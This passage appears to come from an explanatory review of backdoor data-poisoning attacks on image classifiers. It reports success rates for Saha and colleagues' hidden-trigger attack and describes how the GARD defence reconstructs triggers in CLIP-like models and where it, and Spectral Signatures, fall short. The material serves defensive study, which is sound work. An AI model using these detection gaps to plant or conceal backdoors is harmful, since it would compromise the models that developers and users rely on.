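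The dependence on a particular network also limits the attack. In a version that used features from an earlier layer, the network classified 50.4% of the patched images correctly when only the last layer was trained, and 64.6% when three layers were trained. Developers who train a network from scratch are probably at less risk, although Saha and colleagues tested only fine-tuning. The attack also needed more poisoned images when there were more classes. With 1,000 classes, 400 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 36%, and 1,000 poisoned images gave 63.4%.

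If the training images don't show the trigger, the defender can examine the trained model instead. *GARD* (2026) does this for models like CLIP by optimising a substitute patch and checking which class it makes more likely. In one test, the real trigger was a 16-by-16 patch in the bottom-right corner, and the substitute was a 32-by-32 patch in the centre. The attacker's target still had the largest average increase in probability of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. But the substitute has to be of roughly the right kind. For another attack, BadVision, the target ranked first when the substitute was a change across the whole image, but 218th when it was a local patch.

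Neither test in *GARD* used the kind of hidden trigger that Saha and colleagues studied, so this remedy is promising but unproven for their attack. It also identifies a class, but not which of its images are poisoned. Since Spectral Signatures mostly failed even when it was given the class, the defender might have to replace all the images in that class with ones from a trusted source.
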